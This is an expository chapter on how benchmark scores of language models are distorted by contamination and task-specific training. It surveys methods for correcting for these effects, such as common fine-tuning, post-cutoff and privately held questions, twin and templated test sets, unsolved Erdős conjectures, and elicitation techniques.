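On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on both the half of the mysteries it had trained on and the half it hadn't. It can't have gained much from remembering particular mysteries, or it would have improved more on the first half. It seems to have learned how to work through mysteries of this type, largely by imitating the reasoning it was trained on. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote that reasoning instead, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's own score of 84%.

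Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplicates cause the gain and that similar material would not be enough. They found that training on the passages closest to MuSR in the Olmo data, none of which were duplicates, barely changed the score. This is a weak test for MuSR because the data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, so even the closest passages were very different. A better test would train the model on new mysteries generated from plans that have no counterpart in MuSR. If these helped as much, the effect would be ordinary training on the test task. The equal gains on the two halves suggest that new mysteries would help as much.

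The control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, provides only weak evidence on whether the MuSR gain is shallow. Before the training, Olmo 3 answered 28% of these puzzles correctly, while guessing would get about 24%. A model that can solve almost none of the puzzles could get noticeably better at detective work and still score near chance. The control scores also have standard errors of about 3.3 points, enough to hide a modest gain. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a flat control is only weak evidence here, and they recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

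The other two benchmarks did not show the same pattern. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, paraphrases made almost no difference, and the score fell to 28% when the experimenters also shuffled the clues and swapped the categories. This result is hard to interpret because the search had found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so the model had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so practice at logic puzzles would not be expected to affect its scores.

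On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the control, another Python benchmark called HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, compared with 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP. Shallow generalization would produce the opposite pattern. Training on exact copies gave no such benefit. Perhaps the model learned more Python from several different solutions to a problem than from one solution repeated. Both gains are uncertain. If the scores are independent, the HumanEval gain is about twice its standard error and the MBPP gain about one and a half times. The experiment therefore found clear shallow generalization on only one of three benchmarks, and the control for that benchmark was poor.

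These runs used an unrealistically high concentration of duplicates. To estimate a realistic one, Spiesberger and colleagues used the candidates they had drawn from the top 0.1% of training examples. Since 40% of these candidates were duplicates, they estimated about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each MBPP item. They then made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items and put these 500 examples into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. They trained three base models, which had only been pretrained, on this set ten times over, and trained copies of the models on a clean set.

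| Model | Unseen items, clean training | Unseen items, with duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest. The clean model finished at chance, which is 50% with two suspects. Halfway through training it had scored 57.4%, and the duplicates added only 5 points relative to that score. The gains of the two Qwen models have stronger statistical support.

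The dose was probably not natural for MuSR, though. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the rate on MBPP, whose exercises are very common, and applied it to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the same data. An appendix mentions only tens to about a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts. If that count covers all the texts and not just the pairs they checked, the rate is more than a thousand times lower than 4 in 10,000. The experiment does show that a fine-tuning set with 5% of its examples drawn from one kind of puzzle can raise scores on new puzzles of that kind by around ten points. It is unknown how many benchmarks get that much coverage in commercial training data.

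### Giving every model the same preparation

Outsiders usually cannot find out how much a model was trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. They tried this on 56 base models from 2021 to 2024, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU and GSM8K (a set of maths word problems), which were among the most influential benchmarks of those years.

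A fair comparison has to allow for the computation spent on pretraining, because more computation generally gives higher scores. They estimated it as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this measure Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens is in the same class as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens ($8.4 \times 10^{23}$ and $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations). They then fitted

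$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Up to the threshold $c_e$ extra computation does not help, and beyond it accuracy rises at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining, and 0 for older ones. The last term, $\epsilon$, is noise. The quantity of interest is $\theta$, the average lead of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation.

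Newer models initially led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same data for each benchmark, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models often improved by ten points or more, while most of the newer ones improved little. Afterwards the difference between the groups was about half a point on each benchmark and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

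Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the method by creating a lead artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. This lead also disappeared when both groups received the common fine-tuning.

Another experiment helps to separate practice from contamination. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice benchmarks, but evaluators usually score them without showing the model the list of options. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one as its answer. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored this way. When the same questions were presented in the style of MMLU, with the options listed and the model asked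 to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. If they had memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats. Similarly, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished when the options were no longer listed. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not know more than the older ones.

The correction did not remove every lead. Before fine-tuning, the newer models led by 1.4 to 3.6 points on five harder benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the difference was negligible on MuSR and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and no longer significant on BBH. A significant lead remained on MMLU Pro (2.4 points, down from 3.6) and on the hardest part of the MATH benchmark (1.3, down from 1.6). Part of the remaining lead on MMLU Pro may exist because its questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. When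 the experimenters cut MMLU Pro to four options as well, the lead shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

The newer models had still made some progress. Practice questions about other subjects can teach a model how to take MMLU but very little law or medicine, so the newer models' lead on that test was mostly test-taking skill. Practice for GSM8K, however, also teaches the subject, since a model trained on 600,000 maths problems learns maths. If the newer models led on GSM8K because their pretraining had included more mathematics, their lead was a real difference in ability, which the older models made up after the same training. The fitted $\theta$ cannot distinguish a lead in ability from a lead in test-taking skill. Comparing models at equal computation also overlooks the benefit of getting the same performance from a smaller model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly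 matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and it is far cheaper to run.

### What happened to emergent abilities

Researchers had called an ability *emergent* if small models performed at chance and larger ones, past some threshold, suddenly did much better. MMLU and GSM8K were standard examples. Such jumps worried people who wanted to forecast the next model's abilities, because they could not predict the jumps from small models' scores.

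Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues refitted their formula to the older models at several points during the fine-tuning and found that the threshold $c_e$ fell. Without practice, models began to beat chance on MMLU at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat chance at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then accounted for 95% of the variation between models, up from 63% without practice. On GSM8K, the threshold fell by a factor of about 17.

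The sharp rise on MMLU remained under the Brier score, which gives graded credit for the probability the model puts on the right answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the rise comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong, which can make a steady improvement in the model's probabilities look like a jump.

Many of the small models, then, probably already had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but could not express it in the required format. The same problem arose with the retrained image classifiers, where nobody could be sure whether training had created an ability or revealed an existing one. The second explanation is more plausible for multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects, but less so for GSM8K.

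### Potential and performance as shipped

When every model gets the same fine-tuning before a test, the score measures what *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls a model's *potential*, rather than its readiness for use. In an invented example, model A scores 80% as shipped and 82% after the common fine-tuning, while model B scores 60% and 85%. Model A is the better choice for a company that wants to start work immediately, but a company that plans to train the model on its own cases has more reason to consider B.

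Zhang and colleagues tested whether potential on one benchmark is informative about others. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, 1,464 times in all. They ranked the models on every benchmark, before and after, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

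where a pair is any two of the models, so that identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average was 0.52 for the models as shipped and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Two benchmarks that had disagreed about the order of roughly 24% of the pairs now disagreed about 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 combinations of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks it went from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of nominally the same skill had ranked the models rather differently as long as preparation was uneven. (The adjusted scores also fit a single general factor more closely.)

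Fine-tuning does not seem to have produced this agreement by itself, for example by making all the models alike. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted web text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning ($\tau = 0.78$).

The finding is narrower than it looks from the headline figures. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after equal preparation their order largely followed the amount of computation used in pretraining. Models that vary this much are easier to rank consistently than half a dozen leading models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also excluded several benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. They trained the models separately for each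 benchmark. The rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, but nobody tested whether a model prepared for the first would do well on the second, which would be evidence of competence.

The correction also requires suitable practice material and the ability to fine-tune the model. Many newer benchmarks do not supply practice material. Providers of commercial models often make fine-tuning difficult, so outsiders can seldom apply the correction to the systems that people argue about most.

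### Training for every common task

Many developers would object that generalization matters little to their customers, who need certain kinds of work done, such as writing code, answering complaints and summarizing contracts. If a developer trains its model on every common task, customers get what they need, whether or not the model could have managed without the training. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work and accept that it is valid. They say models might be useful in the real world even if their generalization were largely shallow.

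They reply that a developer who trains for the tested tasks should say so, since the usual statistical reading of a test score assumes that training and test data are separate. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between training examples, however well a model does it, amounts in practice to handling new kinds of tasks. I think the first point settles what a developer may claim.

If a model was trained on the kind of task being tested, a high score supports the claim that it does that kind of task well. The broader claim that it can reason or program in general requires a separate test, on tasks the developer did not train it for.

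How practical it is to train a model for every common task depends on how much training on one task helps with others. Developers now do much of this training in *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are simulated workplaces, websites or games where a model acts step by step and receives a grade. A few environments would be enough if practice in one helped in all the others. If practice helps only in the environment where it takes place, developers need one for every kind of work, and unusual jobs will be left out.

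In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two small Qwen2.5 models and five public environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game. They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. Models gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment they had trained in, with an average of 46. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, with an overall mean gain of about 3.

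Training transferred well within an environment. The larger model, trained only on easy shopping tasks, improved by 60 points on hard ones. Transfer between environments was erratic. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its shopping score from 29% to 47%, but training it to move around a grid world cut the score to 10%. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and in what the model sees and can do. They also report that training on several environments, one after another or mixed together, gave better overall results with little forgetting, which favours training on many tasks.

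The evidence on commercial environments comes from Surge AI, a company that builds them. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated seller of computer parts, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The model acts as a customer-support agent, and a second language model checks its work against criteria written by experts. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 points on a test of calling software functions, 7.4 on a test of retail customer service and 6.8 on Tool Decathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 applications.

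Relative to the gain in the training environment, that is far more transfer than Xi and colleagues found. The model was much larger and the environment richer. Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but establishing this would take a comparison with a model trained in a plainer environment, and they report none. The outside tests were also closer to the training than household tasks are to web shopping. Retail customer service is nearly the same job in another shop, and all three tests depend on skill with software tools. Tool Decathlon is the best evidence of the three for a wider ability, because its tasks cover so many applications. A buyer whose work is unlike customer support would still want a control benchmark from her own field, preferably chosen by someone who does not sell the environment.

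## Building tests from problems the model has not met

An evaluator who cannot inspect a model's training data can test the model on questions that its developer had no chance to include. For example, a model trained on data collected last year cannot have trained on a copy of a question written this week. It may still have trained on a semantic duplicate, because somebody may have posed nearly the same problem years earlier. If the question has an old format, the model may also have practiced that kind of task.

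### Questions dated after the training data

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming contest problems and their publication dates. An evaluator can use these dates to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. In the original study, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023 than on older ones, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly level. The method needs a steady supply of new problems, because each one stops being useful for testing models whose training data was collected after it was published.

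*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses questions from JEE Advanced, the annual entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The 2025 exam took place on 18 May, and the answers appeared on 2 June. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 questions than on those from 2019 to 2024, while OpenAI's o3 scored 4.7 points lower and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower. Open models scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points higher. The 2025 set has only 190 items, so each score has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and any one of these drops could be chance. All three models scored lower, but they answered the same questions, and a harder exam would lower all their scores.

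Leading models still beat open ones by 28 to 37 points on the 2025 questions, so memory of old papers cannot explain their lead. *mmJEE-Eval* also notes that models released after 2 June did no better on the new exam than earlier ones, and concludes that the answers had not leaked into training. Release dates are poor evidence for that, because developers usually finish collecting data months before a release.

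### Allowing for harder questions

A drop from old questions to new ones may only mean that the new ones are harder. To correct for this, an evaluator needs a reference model that trained on neither set. Its drop estimates the difference in difficulty, which the evaluator subtracts from the drop of the model under suspicion. Here is an invented case:

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
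|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| Reference | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

$$(85 - 77) - (60 - 57) = 5 \text{ points}$$

So 3 of the 8 points come from harder questions and the other 5 are the estimated effect of exposure.

The subtraction assumes that the harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true of models at different levels. One could instead assume that both models' log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, change by the same amount. The reference model's log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.28. If the suspect model's log-odds would have fallen by as much without exposure, its 77% on the new questions means it should have scored 79% on the old ones, and exposure added about 6 points. Neither estimate is very precise. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 5-point estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points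 if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

Suitable reference models are hard to find. A model old enough to have seen neither set may be so weak that it gets only 2% of the old questions right, in which case its score cannot drop by 3 points however hard the new ones are. A stronger model may have trained on the old questions too, so that its own drop is partly due to exposure and the correction removes too much. On the Indian exam, using the open models as a makeshift reference would raise GPT-5's drop from 5.3 points to between 5.5 and 7.2, but these models score far lower than GPT-5 and may well have trained on past papers themselves.

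Even with a perfect reference model, the result measures only an advantage specific to the old questions. Training on the test task raises scores on both sets, so most of its effect cancels out.

### A newly written twin of an old benchmark

An evaluator can commission new questions instead of waiting for them to appear. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, describe GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems of a given estimated difficulty and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems still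 tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers discarded another 170 to make the answer sizes match.

They then looked for remaining differences between GSM1k and GSM8K. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new set was about as hard, perhaps slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because models of that generation solve very few such problems.

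Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But Phi-2, which fell by 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models can reason, but less well than their benchmark scores suggest.

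The leading models' scores did not drop, perhaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, which favours the second explanation, since it would be odd for a company to clean only its largest model's data. The absence of a drop is therefore poor evidence of clean training data, because a model that can solve every problem gains nothing from having seen some of them.

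*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores could also come from imperfect matching or from habits tied to GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes an easy check of whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using only incidental features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked for those features. The check would miss a difference in difficulty that those features don't reflect.

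A model can't score well on a twin test by memorizing the original problems, but it can still benefit from practice on the task. GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that anything a developer did to prepare a model for GSM8K should also help on GSM1k. The comparison also stops working when scores approach 100%. The best models had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so the comparison can reveal little about the models of 2025 and 2026.

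### Old problems with new names and numbers

An easier way to get new items is to turn old ones into templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables and generated 50 versions of each. A model that has only stored the old answer will get the new versions wrong. But the solution steps stay the same, so every version is a semantic duplicate of a published problem.

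Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 problems than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, suspected contamination and hypothesized more broadly that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

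They also thought it telling that scores varied so much between versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst of the 50 versions differed by more than 12 points, and for Phi-3.5-mini by about 15. They would not expect that from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. Yet if a child has an 80% chance on every question and takes 50 tests of 100 questions each, her best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The spread is smaller if she always gets some questions right. So chance alone could explain variation of this size.

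The drops themselves have come under dispute. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. The 50 versions of a problem share its difficulty, so 5,000 versions carry much less information than 5,000 separate problems. The reanalysis allows for this with the model

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_j$$

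where $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a right answer to version $i$ of problem $j$, $V_{ij}$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and $u_j$ is the problem's own difficulty. If new versions are harder for a model than the originals, $\beta_1$ is negative. It differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had reported no significant increase. They measured a problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a problem with the numbers 5 and 200 scores $0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0$. When they added this measure to the equation, the new versions no longer had a significant effect for 4 of the 8 models. When they had the models write Python code for the calculation, the large-number effect disappeared. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral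 7B, seemed to depend purely on learned patterns.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model had no drop, especially with only 100 original problems. Most models' scores dropped, which is some evidence that the drop is real, but weaker evidence than if their results were independent. All the models answered the same problems, and larger numbers would have lowered all their scores together. The average drop is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence of contamination and even weaker evidence about reasoning.

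The most quoted finding came from a separate set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 points across the set, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

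Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) built a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 added a remark to each of 1,000 problems, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and passed only 117 as ones that no sensible reader would take into account. One rejected remark was that three of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his total.

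On the unfiltered problems, the drops were about as large as Apple's. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version was the one current in 2024, so newer models do not explain the difference. The filter may have favoured remarks that language models can easily ignore, but a more lenient filter that kept 36% of the problems gave the same result.

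Much of the original drop may therefore have come from ambiguous questions, which would make it the kind of undeserved difficulty that Messick described. But ambiguity doesn't excuse every error, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis. Without Apple's data, nobody can count how many of its remarks were as clear as the one about kiwis.

Evaluators can also keep the facts of a question and change the wording. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 points across six models, and they attribute the drop to reliance on familiar phrasing. But indirect questions are harder for people too, and the study had no reference model to correct for that. In a plainer rewording, GPT-4o's own score rose by almost 9 points. The scoring may also have been faulty, since DeepSeek-R1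 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely more than guessing.

### Familiar tasks under unusual rules

An evaluator can make memorized answers useless by changing the rules of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues used 11 familiar tasks with altered assumptions, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, or a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0.

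Addition in base 9 is a clear example. Digits run from 0 to 8, and the places stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. To add 27 and 62, we start with the ones column, where 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100. In base 10, the same sum is $25 + 56 = 81$. A model that adds in base 10 out of habit will answer 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

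GPT-4 and the other models of the time did better than guessing under most of the changed rules but clearly worse than under the normal ones. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the experimenters also asked simpler questions about the changed rules, such as which number comes next when counting in the new base.

Most adults would also do worse in base 9, at least at first, but that wouldn't mean they cannot add. A drop in accuracy shows that practice in base 10 contributed to the normal score, but not whether the model lacks a general method of addition or has one that it applies unreliably in unfamiliar conditions. Unusual rules also don't guarantee that the model has had no relevant training, because programmers often write about bases 8 and 16, and textbooks explain how to convert between any two bases. If the harness includes Python, the model can use it to convert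 the numbers, add them and convert them back, and the score then reflects its ability to use Python.

A model can apply the same rule less accurately when the correct answer is improbable text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Language models learn to produce probable text, so they tend to err towards likely sentences when the correct answer is unlikely.

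In a follow-up the next year, the same group found that OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It still did better on probable outputs than on improbable ones. Swapping in unusual names, numbers or sentences may therefore make a question harder even for a model that has seen neither version. This may partly explain the results for larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, since large numbers are rarer in text than small ones.

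### Questions kept private

Keeping questions secret protects them for longer than relying on their having been written after a model was trained. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k for this reason. They promised to publish it once three open models with separate origins reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 if that came sooner. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the questions to its developer's servers. They thought it unlikely that developers would train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case any did.

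OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems on which its own models are tested. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, written in late 2025, the hardest tier had 48 private problems, and OpenAI had access to 28 of them with their solutions. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

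The two groups contain too few problems for outsiders to reliably detect misuse by comparing an OpenAI model's scores on them. If a model solved 50% of the 28 and 30% of the 20, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 14 points. A very high score is easier to interpret. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems, or all but one. If OpenAI still had access to no more than 28 of these, Astra must have solved at least 14 problems that OpenAI had never seen.

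That corrected set also illustrates the main cost of secrecy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Anyone can download a public benchmark and look for mistakes, as engineers did with SWE-bench, but with a private one outsiders depend on the owner to find and admit them. They also have to trust the owner's account of who has seen the questions. (ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks, likewise keeps some of its puzzles from the public.)

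Secrecy does not rule out training on the test task, as long as the developer knows the format and the subject.

### Looking up answers during the test

Many models now work as agents that can search the web. For these models, using recent problems or keeping test problems out of the training data offers little protection. A contest problem published after a model's training cutoff may have a worked solution online by the next morning. An agent that finds the solution will submit the correct answer without having solved the problem, so its score measures its ability to search.

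Epoch AI allowed web search in some of its Tier 4 runs. The problems were not public, and mathematicians look up papers too, so an agent that found a useful theorem was doing legitimate work. This reasoning holds only while the problems stay off the web. A search query may also contain most of the question, which reveals it to the company that runs the search engine.

The evaluator can instead cut the agent's internet connection and supply a fixed library. The evaluator then knows exactly what the agent could read, but has taken away a tool that many users would have, so the score may be lower than in ordinary use.

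### Unsolved problems

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution is neither in the training data nor on the web. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) builds a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose the conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult. To be included, a conjecture had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

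The evaluator has no known answer to mark the work against, so the model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a separate program checks every step. The model works in a container with no network connection, using mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers, none later than 2022. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

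In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's prices were not yet public during the run, so the harness calculated its costs at another model's rates. Its unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405.

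They also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied harnesses, and reported them separately from the benchmark score:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

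Astra resolved both of its benchmark successes, 74 and 126, every time it tried, so they were not lucky runs. The other three solutions show how much a result depends on the budget and the number of attempts. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The fixed protocol matters because a company that announced only the five solutions would give a very different impression from a score of 3%.

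The score may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, for which the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's standard library lacked.

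Unsolved problems give the strongest assurance of any test design that the training data contains no complete solution, but the data may still cover the methods needed. A famous conjecture may turn out to need only a small change to a known technique, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that it is hard to say how much of a solution is new. This hardly matters to a mathematician who wants the conjecture settled, but anyone who wants to know whether the model can produce new ideas will have to wait for specialists to read the proofs.

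The protection also ends as people and AI systems solve the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. No model tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned those solutions. For later models, Epoch AI suggests excluding problems solved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair but makes the test harder, because the problems solved first are likely to be the easier ones. If evaluators removed all 17, Astra's score in the benchmark run would drop from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51.

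## Methods for drawing out a model's best performance

With larger budgets and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems it had failed in the benchmark run. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a model's limits until the tester has tried to raise it.

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts for comparison. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solution. In 2025, critics of AI companies' safety reports pointed out that Anthropic had obtained 0.21 on part of RE-Bench from a model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had earlier obtained 0.51 on the same part with the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the difference between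 the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Better prompts and tools may not explain all of the difference between testers, because METR takes the best of several attempts and varies the time allowed, which can raise a score by itself.

### Instructions and worked examples

The simplest methods change only the text the model receives. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 scored higher when the prompt described the task in plain language and when it included more worked examples. Larger models gained more from the examples. Another method, chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

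Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques in a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose that a model trained with computation $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and that a model without the technique would need computation $C'$ to reach the same score. Then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

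For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain from tool use on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
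|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
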